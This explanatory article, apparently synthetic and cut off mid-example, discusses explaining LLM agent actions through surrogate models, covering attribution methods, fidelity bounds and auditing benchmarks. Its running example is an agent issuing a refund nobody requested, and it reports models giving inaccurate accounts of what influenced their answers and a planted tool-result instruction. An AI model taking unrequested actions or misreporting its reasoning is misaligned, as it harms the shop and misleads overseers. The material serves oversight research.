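# Explaining an LLM agent through a surrogate model: when the attribution describes the surrogate instead of the agent

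## What it means to explain one model through another

An LLM agent is a large language model that carries out a task in steps by reading messages and tool results and choosing actions, such as looking up an order or paying out money. An attribution is a set of scores for how much each part of what the model has read contributed to a given action. Most attribution methods need the model's weights or at least its output probabilities, but the companies behind many widely used models give outsiders neither. Analysts therefore often compute the scores on a second, open model. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) use the term "surrogate problem" for the question of when a measurement on an open model supports a claim about a closed one.

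Suppose a shop's customer-service agent runs on a closed model, behind an API that returns the model's text and little else. A customer asks for news of a late parcel, and the agent issues a refund that nobody requested. The log holds the system instructions, the customer's message, a memory entry noting that past refunds earned high ratings, the courier's tracking result and the agent's written reasoning. No tool failed and the customer may be delighted, so a search for errors finds nothing. Explaining the refund means finding which part of the log led to it. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a similar case as an illustration and trace the refund to the memory entry.

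The shop's model is the target, the model whose behaviour needs explaining. Its policy assigns a probability p(a | H) to each possible action *a* after a history *H*. The history at step t is everything the agent has observed and done so far, (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), and the trajectory is the ordered record of the whole run. An analyst splits the history into parts, such as messages or sentences, and scores how much each part contributed to the refund. A surrogate is a second language model whose probabilities the analyst uses to compute those scores, instead of the target's.

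### Four ways of scoring a history

All four methods start from the log-probability of the action the agent took. An action a is a string of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), so log p(a | H) is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the history H and the tokens before it.

Leave-one-out attribution deletes one part and records the change:

LOO(i) = log p(a | H) − log p(a | H without part i)

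If removing the memory entry makes the refund much less likely, the entry gets a high score. When the choice is between two answers, Chlenski and colleagues replace the log-probability with the log-odds, log p(refund | H) − log p(status update | H), which needs only two numbers from the model. The usual objection is that deleting a step can create a history the agent would never see in real use, such as a tracking request with no tracking result after it, so the agent's response may be a poor guide to the real run. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) rejects removal for this reason and alters or resamples steps instead.

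The likelihood gain avoids holes in the record by revealing the history in order. With H≤i for the history up to and including part i,

gain(i) = log p(a | H≤i) − log p(a | H≤i−1)

A part scores high if the refund becomes much more likely at the moment the part appears.

A third family deletes many parts at once, at random, and fits a straight-line model to the results. The idea goes back to LIME, a 2016 method for explaining any classifier; Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, brought it to text that a language model generates from a context. Let v be a list of ones and zeros that marks which parts stay in, and f(v) the probability of the original response given only those parts. The method draws n such lists uniformly, converts each probability to g(v) = log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))], and finds the weights w and constant b that minimise

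Σ (g(v) − w·v − b)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

The weight wᵢ is the score of part i. The second term pushes most weights to zero, based on evidence that a few sentences usually account for a statement. It also keeps the number of deletions low. In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

These three methods can disagree about a single model. Suppose the shop's memory holds two entries praising refunds, and the refund's score rises by 4 whether one or both are present. Leave-one-out gives each entry 0, because the other entry remains. The likelihood gain gives 4 to whichever comes first and 0 to the second. The linear fit, with enough deletions and a negligible penalty term, gives 2 to each. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared the first two methods on 1,349 agent runs with annotated causes. Leave-one-out ranked the annotated cause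 first in 54% of runs and the likelihood gain in 37%, but on ordinary task actions leave-one-out did so in 37% and the likelihood gain in 62%. So a comparison between a surrogate and its target has to use the same method for both, or it will mix differences between methods with differences between models.

Gradient methods delete nothing. They measure how sharply the action's log-probability would respond to a tiny change in eⱼ, the vector of numbers that represents token j inside the model, and add up the sizes of those responses over the tokens of a part:

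grad(i) = Σ over tokens j in part i of ‖∂ log p(a | H) / ∂eⱼ‖₁

The size of the derivative is never negative, so a sentence that made the agent less likely to issue the refund can score as high as one that made it more likely. Computing the derivative also requires the weights, while the other three methods need only the probability of a fixed text after an edited history.

In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) ran all four on small open models to explain actions of GPT-4.1, a closed model, in customer service and similar tasks. Their gradient version contrasts the action with an alternative (here, "proceed without a refund") by presenting them as options A and B, then repeats the comparison with the labels swapped and averages the two results. The computing requirements below are for Granite 3.3-2B, which has about two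 billion parameters.

| Method | Access needed | Average passes per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Log-probability of a fixed action | 41 forward | 12.9 |
| Likelihood gain | Log-probability of a fixed action | 41 forward | 7.1 |
| Linear fit (ContextCite) | Log-probability of a fixed action | 64 forward | 16.0 |
| Gradients, with contrast | Weights | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2.8 |

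### When no second model is needed

Qian and colleagues did not need a surrogate, because Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, produced all eight of their test trajectories and also supplied the probabilities used to explain them. They used the likelihood gain to find the important steps, then scored the sentences inside those steps. Each sentence's score is the sum of its leave-one-out drop and a second term for how well the sentence supports the action by itself, log p(a | sentence) − log p(a | H≤i).

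One of the eight runs resembles the refund case. In it, a financial assistant instructed to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 ergonomic chair, and the highest score went to the user's earlier report that an expensive laptop had paid for itself. The combined score's top-ranked sentence was one that all five annotators had marked in 93.75% of cases, compared with 81.25% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. These figures equal 15/16 and 13/16, so the difference may be two items. The gradient method ran out of memory on the longer histories. This is weak evidence for preferring one method over another, but every score came from the policy that had acted, so an error in the attribution could not have come from a mismatch between two models.

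### Why analysts turn to a surrogate

The shop cannot copy that arrangement. It cannot compute gradients without access to the model's weights, and the other three methods also fail if the API returns no log-probabilities. Chlenski and colleagues could include GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in their experiments because those models' APIs return log-probabilities for the most likely next tokens. They had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which return none. Newer models have tended to drop log-probabilities. A developer quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, gives the error message for the GPT-5 series as "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." On Google's forum, J_Kvt reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that those two models return none, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Anthropic's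 documentation for its OpenAI-compatible interface lists the log-probability field as "ignored".

Even then, a surrogate is not the only option. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, alters one step of a recorded run, lets the agent itself decide everything that follows, and repeats this K times to see how the outcomes shift. The shop would replace the memory entry, run the agent fifty times and count refunds. The result would describe the target itself, but it would be imprecise, since with fifty runs and a refund rate near one half, the standard error of the rate is about seven percentage points. The method would also be expensive, because the shop would need a fresh batch of runs for every part of the log it wanted to test. The provider must still serve the same version of the model, and the shop must be able to reproduce the tools' replies without paying out real money.

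An analyst may use a surrogate to save computation even when the weights are open. Leave-one-out takes one pass through the model for each part of the history plus one for the whole, which for a long history can require far more computation than generating the action did. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) had a 70-billion-parameter model write the response and a smaller model of the same family compute its probability under each deletion. Replacing 70 billion parameters with 8 billion cuts the computation about ninefold, and with caching and a coarse-to-fine search the saving can exceed 300-fold. They also describe a compromise in which the small model discards the low-scoring parts and the large one rescores the rest. An analyst who chose a surrogate to save computation can do this, and can also check the surrogate against the target on a sample, but the shop can do neither because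 it cannot run the target.

### Three kinds of surrogate, and a second meaning of the word

The simplest surrogate is an off-the-shelf language model, used without further training. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues use small models this way, and *AttriBoT* uses a smaller model from the same family as the target. These models weren't trained to imitate the agent under study, so any similarity comes from shared data, shared design or the task itself. An analyst can instead train a language model to imitate the agent, using records of what it did after each history.

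The third kind is a model simple enough to read. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) distils an agent's policy into a decision tree, using an imitation procedure that collects situations from both the agent's runs and the tree's own. The explanation for an action is the chain of tests that leads to it, such as "the memory mentions refunds" and "the parcel is late", both answered yes. However, someone must first turn the history into these yes-or-no features, and the explanation cannot include a feature that nobody thought of. From here on, "surrogate" means a language model of the first or second kind.

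Much of the literature uses "surrogate" to mean a linear fit rather than a second language model. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues call the linear fit inside ContextCite a "surrogate model", and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes "surrogate modeling" as a general technique of the same sort. "Linear explainer" is a safer name. Its weights apply to one action after one history, so the analyst has to fit a new one for the next action, whereas a surrogate language model can be used for any number of histories. An analysis can also use both. When Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues run ContextCite on Granite to explain GPT-4.1, the linear explainer approximates Granite, and Granite stands in for GPT-4.1. A paper that reports a "faithful surrogate" may have tested only the linear fit, and even a perfect fit to Granite's probabilities is no evidence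 about GPT-4.1.

### The fidelity gap

Fix the history, the action and the method. Let A_T(i) be the score that the method would give part i if the probabilities came from the target, and A_S(i) the score if they come from the surrogate. The fidelity gap is the difference:

gap(i) = A_S(i) − A_T(i)

Suppose the attribution method scores the memory entry 4.0 and the tracking result 0.3 on the surrogate, but would score them 0.5 and 3.1 on the target if anyone could run it there (the figures are invented). The claim "the memory entry drove the refund" would then be true of the surrogate but false of the shop's agent, and the shop would clean out its memory store while tracking results kept triggering refunds. A difference in scores does less harm if it preserves the ranking, as it would if every surrogate score were exactly twice the target's.

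A second error often sits on top of this one. A method that relies on random deletions does not return A_S(i) itself but an estimate of it, Â_S(i), which changes a little with every new draw. The distance between the score in hand and the score the shop wants is therefore

Â_S(i) − A_T(i) = [Â_S(i) − A_S(i)] + [A_S(i) − A_T(i)]

The first bracket is sampling error and the second is the fidelity gap. More deletions shrink the first but not the second. For ContextCite, A_S(i) is the weight the fit would converge to with unlimited deletions. If the surrogate's responses are not linear, as with the two redundant memory entries, the fit stays imperfect even then, but this is a limitation of the method and would also occur on the target. Leave-one-out on an open model with exact probabilities involves no random sampling, so the first bracket is zero and the whole discrepancy is the fidelity gap.

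In practice, repeating the attribution separates the two errors. Chlenski and colleagues resampled attributions five times and found a squared correlation of at least 0.913 between repeats, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Different models agreed with one another far less, so noise cannot explain most of the disagreement between them. The shop can run the same test on its surrogate. Stable scores would mean it has used enough deletions, but a surrogate that differs from the agent can still give the same wrong ranking every time.

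## Deciding what the explanation has to be true of

How much a fidelity gap matters depends on how someone wants to use the score. Suppose the surrogate gives the memory entry the highest score for the shop's unrequested refund. An engineer might take the score to show dependence, meaning that the agent would not have paid without the entry. An auditor might take it to show origin, meaning that the information in the refund call came from the entry. A manager might take it to show only relevance, meaning that the entry is worth reading because it plainly has to do with refunds.

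The source of the information in an agent's action, the evidence a person would consider relevant to it, and the input that caused it can all differ. Suppose an agent issues a refund using an order number that came from the customer's message and was repeated in the tracking result. A manager asked to mark what bears on the refund would probably mark the tracking result, since a late parcel is the usual reason for a refund. But the agent may have issued it only because of an entry in its memory.

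### Dependence, origin and relevance

If an answer depended on a piece of information, the target would have answered differently without it, and one can test this by running the target again. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) ask a model a question along with information that points to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion. If the model gives that answer, they ask four more times without the information. They classify the information as influential if the answer comes back at most once and non-influential if it comes back three or four times, and they leave the case unscored if it comes back twice. A suggestion is therefore non-influential if the model would have given the same answer anyway, however sensible the suggestion looks.

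The agent's own account of what it relied on may not be accurate enough to replace the shop's reruns. Zhou and colleagues asked eleven frontier models for such accounts. Nine of them cited a user's suggestion in only 1–31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini cited it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference.

An explanation of where an agent's statement came from has to be true of the record. In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) describe an airline's agent that tells a customer travel insurance will cover a full refund. The statement traces back to the customer's mention of a health problem and an insurance field in a lookup result, which the agent had combined in an earlier message. A single round of attribution gives the highest score to the cancellation notice just before the statement, even though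 the notice contains nothing about insurance. Their method repeats the attribution on each agent message it finds, and follows each tool result back to the call that produced it, until it reaches something the user or the system instructions supplied.

Origin and dependence can differ even without a second model. If the shop's agent wrote in its reasoning that past refunds had earned high ratings, deleting the memory entry but keeping that reasoning may leave the refund just as likely. Leave-one-out would then score the entry near zero, although the information came from it.

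Whether an explanation is relevant depends on its readers. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will rely on reasons the model never used.

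Of the three claims, only dependence is about the target's behaviour. If another model had produced the same log, the order number would still have come from the customer's message, and the manager would still have marked the tracking result. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) make a similar point in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, where citations that support an output remain valid whichever model wrote it. A surrogate can still get origin or relevance wrong, but the analyst can check its answer against the log or with a reader. A difference between the surrogate and the target is enough to make a claim about dependence false, and the log may not show the error.

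The origin of an answer is harder to establish when the model could already have had the information. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that has already learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a retrieved document containing the same fact. The document supports the answer but did not contribute to it. Under the paper's definition, a citation is faithful only if the document both supports the statement and causally affects it.

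*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) measures how loosely citations can be tied to content. Khan and Bhuyan had a 7-billion-parameter model answer questions with citations from five retrieved passages, copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked again. The model moved its citation to the edited passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of statements on three Wikipedia-based datasets, and 2.9% on a web-based one. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the edit, it cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, though the Ledger article was still among the passages.

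### RoPE-LIME and the 50 labelled questions

*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) uses Qwen-8B, a small open model, to explain answers from gpt-4o-mini, a closed OpenAI model. It starts from gSMILE, a method that *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) applies to another closed OpenAI model. gSMILE alters the prompt many times, has the closed model answer each version, and fits a linear explainer to the changes in the answers. Each altered prompt requires a new query, and a small edit can take the answer in a different direction.

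RoPE-LIME queries the closed model once and keeps the answer. Qwen-8B then computes the probability of that answer under each altered prompt. RoPE-LIME fits its linear explainer to those probabilities, giving more weight to prompts closer to the original. A word's score is the absolute value of its coefficient, as a share of the total.

To compare RoPE-LIME with gSMILE, Picov and Goru took 50 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and labelled the five most influential words in each by hand. Both methods used 60 altered prompts per question. RoPE-LIME reached an F1 of 0.508 and gSMILE 0.368. F1 combines the share of chosen words that were labelled with the share of labelled words that were chosen. If a method also picks five words, these scores mean about 2.5 matches per question for RoPE-LIME and 1.8 for gSMILE. The difference is too large to be due to chance.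 However, RoPE-LIME scored only 0.563 and gSMILE 0.431 on AUROC, which measures the whole ordering of the words and is 0.5 for a random order.

Picov and Goru conclude that "faithful and practical" interpretability does not require repeated queries to the closed model. Their results support "practical" but can't support "faithful", because gpt-4o-mini contributed only the text of its answers to RoPE-LIME's score. A second closed model could give the same 50 answers because it saw the questions in training and recognises each from its opening words. Qwen-8B would then receive the same questions and answers, produce the same attributions and get the same F1. But the second model would depend on words that nobody had labelled, so a faithful attribution for it could score close to zero.

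gSMILE's lower score is ambiguous for the same reason. Its regenerated answers may be too noisy to give good attributions, or gpt-4o-mini may really depend on words that people would not pick. The labels are the same in either case. Comparing the two sets of attributions with each other would have been a start, since the experiment had already sent gpt-4o-mini 3,000 altered prompts, though it would have mixed the difference between the methods with the difference between the models.

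Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human labels to test faithfulness. They argue that if people could tell which words drove a model, nobody would need the explanation. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) also provides direct evidence that one set of labels can't stand for every model. It tests words that people had marked as important in six datasets by checking how far models' predictions depended on them, and finds that the fit varies greatly from model to model. No agreed test has replaced labels, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still lists validating faithfulness as an open problem.

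### Answering an auditor's question from the log

Liu and colleagues, whose small models explained GPT-4.1's actions in the earlier cost comparison, make a more careful claim about a harder task. Given an auditor's question about one action, the method has to find the step in the log that answers it. Their benchmark has 1,396 such questions, 1,141 about runs of GPT-4.1 and 255 about runs of the open model Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-5.6 drafted the reference answers and people checked them. One question asks which step first supplied the ZIP code in a change of address. The customer had told the agent to look the address up, so the right answer is the order record where the code first appeared. A later step that reused the code counts as wrong.

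The method works on each small model as follows:

1. Give the model the log up to the action.
2. Write an alternative action that leaves out whatever the auditor is asking about. For the ZIP code, it is to act without committing to that code.
3. Present the two actions as options A and B, in both orders as before. J is the average amount by which the model's raw score for the real action's letter exceeds its raw score for the alternative's.
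4. Compute the usual gradient score for each token i in the log, with J in place of the action's log-probability: aᵢ = ‖∂J / ∂eᵢ‖₁.
5. Multiply aᵢ by exp(Rᵢ / τ), where Rᵢ is the cosine similarity between the token's embedding and the average embedding of the main words in the auditor's question. A smaller τ gives the question's wording more influence.
6. Add up the results over the tokens of each step, divide by the square root of the number of tokens, and rank the steps.

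The contrast in steps 2 and 3 lets two questions about the same action get different answers. Step 5 is different because Rᵢ depends only on the wording of the question and the log. With Granite 3.3-2B as the small model, adding Rᵢ raised the mean reciprocal rank, which equals 1 if the right step always comes first, from 0.66 to 0.69. This brought the ranking closer to the labels, but it gives no reason to think the ranking better reflects what GPT-4.1 depended on.

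The full system runs three models of two to three billion parameters. When their first choices differ, a 4-billion-parameter model picks among their candidates. On 1,041 held-out questions about GPT-4.1, the system found the right source 64.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the four commercial models that Liu and colleagues prompted with the same logs, did so 60.4% of the time.

| What the auditor asks | Example | Small models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
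|---|---|---|---|
| Policy basis | Which rule governed this cancellation? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Origin of a value | Which step first supplied this ZIP code? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Effect of a failure | Why did the agent repeat the account lookup? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour | What led the agent to send this money? | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| All questions | | 64.5% | 60.4% |

The overall lead is modest, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (61.2–67.8% and 57.3–63.6%). Despite this lead, there is a large deficit on the origin of values, the most direct of the four questions about origin. Reviewers had flagged 17.6% of the benchmark's questions because another source was also plausible. Without those questions, the scores were 70.4% and 67.9%.

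GPT-4.1, prompted with logs of its own runs, found the right source in only 57.1% of cases. It had no visible advantage from having taken the actions, as we would expect if any capable reader could find the answers in the log.

Liu and colleagues describe their task as "distinct from causal attribution over the acting model's internal computation", and write that the recovered evidence does not establish causal mechanisms inside the agent's model. They call the small models "attribution proposers", which suggest steps to look at, and do not present them as approximations of GPT-4.1's own scores. In the introduction they go a little further and say that a small model's gradients help predict which context was relevant to the acting model's decision. The experiments support this for context that annotators judged relevant, but nobody removed that context and ran GPT-4.1 again.

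### What a labelled "root cause" measures

A benchmark's terms can make it unclear which claim it tests. Chen and colleagues collected 1,351 agent runs for *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, the source of the earlier comparison of leave-one-out with the likelihood gain. The agent carried out its task in 409 runs, did something unsafe in 532, and refused in 410. Each run has one component marked as the "root cause" of the behaviour, and some unsafe runs also have a chain of intermediate steps.

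A language model assigns these labels from the finished log. A program then checks that the cause precedes the action and that the steps are in order. A second round of model review checks the labels against the definitions, and people verify the annotations. The procedure does not include rerunning the agent without the marked component, so the label records what a careful reader of the log takes to be the cause. That is a judgement about which component is relevant to the action, and often about where the action originated. In one run, the agent did not follow an instruction planted in a tool result, and the user's request is labelled as the cause of what it did instead. That label is very likely right, but it is inferred from what the action looks like. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some runs may have other plausible explanations.

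A method can also match many of these labels without using any model. In 511 of the 1,349 runs they evaluated, the marked cause is the component just before the action. A rule that always chose that component would be right in 38% of runs, slightly more often than the likelihood gain was. Leave-one-out did clearly better, so it finds something beyond position, but these labels can't show whether the agent depended on it.

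### The case for a surrogate that does not imitate

A surrogate that doesn't imitate the agent can still be useful, because much of an auditor's work concerns the record. Did the agent have the customer's confirmation before it cancelled the booking? Which document did this account number come from? The answers are in the log and would be the same whichever model had produced it. A surrogate that points to the right step among dozens saves the auditor time, and the auditor can check that step in the log. A wrong suggestion wastes a few minutes. Used this way, the surrogate is a search tool, so it doesn't need to resemble GPT-4.1.

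The experimental evidence favours this use. Tang and colleagues had open models trace conversations that GPT-4.1 had conducted. With the two strongest scoring methods, their repeated tracing raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87% on average. The gain from repeating the tracing and the ranking of the scoring methods were the same whether or not the tracing model had written the conversation. Liu and colleagues found that, on the open model's runs, some surrogates matched the labels better than the acting model did, even though they reproduced its actions less often.

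An older debate about simpler models also offers a principled defence. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that an attribution can aim to describe either the model or the world the data came from, and that the right aim depends on the application. A loan applicant needs to know what the lender's model responds to. A biologist who fits a model to measurements of cells wants to learn about the cells. *ExplainerPFN* (2026), which estimates attributions for tabular data without querying the model that made the predictions, acknowledges that it can only be true to the data. An auditor who asks where an account number came from wants to learn about the log, just as the biologist wants to learn about the cells.

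The defence covers only questions that can be answered from the log. Suppose the surrogate attributes a confirmation request to the policy clause that requires confirmation. The clause justifies the request, and an auditor checking compliance may need nothing more. But the agent might ask for confirmation because of its training, and keep asking even if someone deleted the clause. A company that rewrites the clause to change the agent's behaviour is assuming that the behaviour depends on the clause. The shop makes the same kind of assumption if it clears its memory store to stop the refunds. Both need the score to be true of the agent, so it matters to them how much the surrogate's responses differ from the agent's.

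## How a small imitation error becomes a large attribution error

Suppose the shop finds an open model whose refund scores match its agent's almost exactly on every history in the log. The shop still could not safely trust that model's attributions, because an attribution compares the score for a real history with the score for an altered one, and the log contains only real histories.

Let T(x) be the target's score for the refund after history x and S(x) the surrogate's, both as log-probabilities or both as log-odds. The imitation error is e(x) = S(x) − T(x). With x∖i for the history without part i, the leave-one-out scores are T(x) − T(x∖i) on the target and S(x) − S(x∖i) on the surrogate, so the fidelity gap is

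gap(i) = e(x) − e(x∖i)

An imitation error cancels out of a memory entry's attribution if it is the same with and without the entry. Suppose the agent writes its refund calls in an unusual format that the surrogate gives a low probability, making S 5 too low both with and without the entry. The surrogate would look like a poor imitator, but its attribution for the entry would be exactly right.

Chlenski and colleagues point out that two models' scores on yes-or-no questions agree partly because both models separate the questions whose answer is yes from those whose answer is no. A leave-one-out score subtracts out this shared offset and the agreement it produces, which helps explain why the median squared correlation between models was 0.718 for outputs but 0.451 for attributions.

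Similar algebra gives the gap for the other deletion methods. For the likelihood gain, the gap is e(H≤i) − e(H≤i−1). For a linear explainer with no penalty term and many random deletions, it is the average error over histories that keep part i minus the average error over histories that drop part i, with errors measured on the scale of g(v). Averaging removes erratic errors but leaves in full any error that appears whenever part i is missing.

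### A bound of twice the error

If the imitation error is at most ε in size on both histories, the gap is at most 2ε. It reaches 2ε when the two errors are as large as possible and have opposite signs, as in this invented case with ε = 0.2:

| | Full history | Without the memory entry | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | −1.0 | −1.3 | 0.3 |
| Surrogate | −1.2 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Surrogate minus target | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

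The memory entry made the refund more likely for the target and slightly less likely for the surrogate. An error of 0.2 in log-probability changes the probability by about a fifth, which many people would call good imitation. The bound is still useful for large scores, because with ε = 0.2, any surrogate attribution above 0.4 in absolute value must have the same sign as the target's.

The ranking of two parts i and j depends on the difference between their attributions:

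A_S(i) − A_S(j) = S(x∖j) − S(x∖i)

The score for the full history drops out, so whether the surrogate ranks the memory entry above the tracking result depends only on its scores for the two cut histories. Its accuracy on the logged history doesn't affect the ranking, but that is usually the only history on which anyone has compared the two models.

### Histories that the agent never met

To use the bound, an analyst needs a value of ε that holds for the cut histories. A typical imitation test replays logged histories and compares the two models' scores, so it gives ε only for complete histories.

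*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) explains why errors on inputs with parts removed can be large. A model learns from training how to respond to inputs like those in its data. On other inputs, its response depends heavily on its random starting weights and the designer's settings. In the paper's example, someone trains a language model to judge the sentiment of single words, then explains a judgement by replacing the word with a blank marker. The marker never appeared in the training data, so the model can't have learned its score from there, but every explanation uses that score.

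For a single model this may not matter much. Hase and colleagues accept that when a trained model's prediction changes after a deletion, the deletion caused the change. If the shop's agent reacts oddly to a missing tracking result, that is a fact about the agent. But the surrogate's odd reaction comes from its own training and random initialization, and the logged histories don't ensure that it matches the agent's.

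Their remedy was to double each training batch with copies that kept between 5% and 50% of the words, under the original label. The models became much more robust to missing text and lost 0.7 points of accuracy on average over six datasets. For a surrogate, the original label may not be right, because the surrogate should respond to a cut history as the target would. The target therefore has to be run on the cut histories to label them.

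The problem may be milder for large language models than for the text classifiers that Hase and colleagues studied. A general-purpose model's training data includes many incomplete conversations, so the model will often continue one sensibly. Two such models may then respond similarly to an incomplete history, but an analyst can't infer this from their agreement on complete histories.

### Two inputs that always occur together

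A surrogate with zero imitation error on every log can still give a completely wrong attribution. Let a = 1 if the memory entry praising refunds is in the history, and b = 1 if the courier reports a delay. Suppose the shop's software loads the memory entry exactly when the courier reports a delay, so a = b in every log. The log-odds of a refund over a status update are 3a for the agent and 3b for the surrogate.

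| Memory entry (a) | Delay (b) | In the logs? | Target | Surrogate | Imitation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | No | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | No | 3 | 0 | −3 |

When the parcel is late, leave-one-out gives the memory entry a score of 3 and the delay a score of 0 on the target, but 0 and 3 on the surrogate. Going by the surrogate, the shop would blame the courier for refunds that its own memory store had triggered. Collecting more logs would not help, because a surrogate with the score 3wa + 3(1 − w)b would fit them perfectly for any w, while attributing 3w to the memory entry and 3(1 − w) to the delay. Running the target once on a late parcel without the memory entry would show which of these surrogates matches it.

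As a pair, the delay and the memory entry score 3 under both models. Deleting both leaves a history with neither, and the logs contain such histories. The shop could safely report that the refund depended on the two together.

The inputs do not have to match perfectly for this to happen. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, take two inputs x₁ and x₂ that are copies of one signal with a little independent noise, plus an unrelated input x₃. They consider the models

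f_α(x) = (1 + α)x₁ + (1 − α)x₂ + x₃

If the signal has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise 0.01, the outputs of f₀ and f₁ typically differ by 0.014. But attributions that replace an input with values from other records score x₁ and x₂ as (x₁, x₂) for f₀ and (2x₁, 0) for f₁. Reducing the noise brings the outputs closer together but doesn't change the difference in scores. Miroshnikov and colleagues recommend finding groups of inputs that depend on one another and scoring each group as a unit.

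### Rare actions

Comparing probabilities can also hide a large error in log-probabilities. Suppose that, after the full history, the target issues a refund with probability 0.02 and the surrogate with probability 0.0002, and that both otherwise send a status update. The refund probabilities differ by only about two percentage points, and the status update is the more likely action for both models. But the log-probabilities of the refund differ by ln(0.02 / 0.0002) = ln 100, or about 4.6.

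Now suppose both models give the refund a probability of 0.0002 without the memory entry. Leave-one-out gives the entry a score of 4.6 on the target and 0 on the surrogate. The target's refund depends on the entry and the surrogate does not respond to it at all, although their probabilities are within two percentage points of each other on both histories.

If two probabilities differ by δ and the smaller is q, their logarithms differ by ln(1 + δ/q). For a gap of two percentage points, that difference is only 0.04 when q is one half, but it grows as q shrinks. The problem is therefore worst for unlikely actions, which are often the ones people want explained.

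Summary measures of imitation give rare actions little weight. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far one distribution is from another, averages the log differences using the target's probabilities as weights, and here it is only 0.07. If attributions were measured in plain probabilities, the gap would still be as large as the attribution itself, because the entry's attribution would be 0.0198 on the target and 0 on the surrogate.

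### Gradients need smoothness

The 2ε bound does not apply to gradient scores. A gradient depends on how steeply a score changes at one point, and two curves can stay very close while one has steep ripples.

Two models usually represent tokens with different vectors, so their raw gradients are not directly comparable. A shared quantity avoids this problem. Let u be a dial that fades the memory entry out, from 0 (fully present) to 1 (gone). The gradient score is then the slope at u = 0, and the gap between the two models is e′(0). Suppose the imitation error is

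e(u) = ε sin(u / ε²)

The error never exceeds ε, but its slope at zero is 1/ε. If ε is 0.01, the outputs differ by at most 0.01 at every setting of the dial, but the gradients at zero differ by 100. A smaller ε makes the gradient difference larger.

Ruling out such ripples restores a bound. Suppose the error's second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes, is at most M in size. Turning the dial from 0 to h changes the error by h·e′(0), give or take Mh²/2. The change cannot exceed 2ε, so

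|e′(0)| ≤ 2ε/h + Mh/2

The right-hand side is smallest at h = 2√(ε/M), provided the dial can turn that far, and this gives

|e′(0)| ≤ 2√(εM)

Edmund Landau proved this inequality in 1913. With M = 1, an imitation error of 0.01 allows a gradient gap of up to 0.2, and an error of 0.0001 allows a gap of up to 0.02. An analyst has to reduce the imitation error by a factor of 100 to reduce the bound on the gradient gap by a factor of 10.

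It is unclear how smooth real models are in this sense. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) define a related property, stability, in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*. It requires the terms of a model's Taylor series to shrink quickly as parts of the prompt fade out. If a model is stable, the number of runs needed to estimate every token's leave-one-out score does not grow with the length of the prompt. They found that the terms shrank in a way consistent with stability in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model. They faded tokens out by gradually masking the model's attention to them, and warn that the property may not hold for other ways of fading. The shop can't use this method for its agent, because an API that accepts only text doesn't let it mask attention gradually.

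### Models that behave alike for different reasons

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) shows how far gradient explanations can differ between models with the same outputs on real data. Its theorem assumes that real data lie on a surface with d dimensions, inside an input space with a much larger number of dimensions, D. The outputs on the data then fix a model's slopes in the d directions along the surface but leave its slopes in the other D − d directions free. So for almost any chosen explanation, there is a model that has identical outputs on all the data and gradients that match the explanation with a mean squared error of at most d/D.

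Their simplest example is a bank that discriminates against women. Its model scores loan applicants by 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, with gender coded as 1 for men and −1 for women. The bank adds a third input, taxes, which are always 0.4 times income, and changes the score to

0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income + 1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes)

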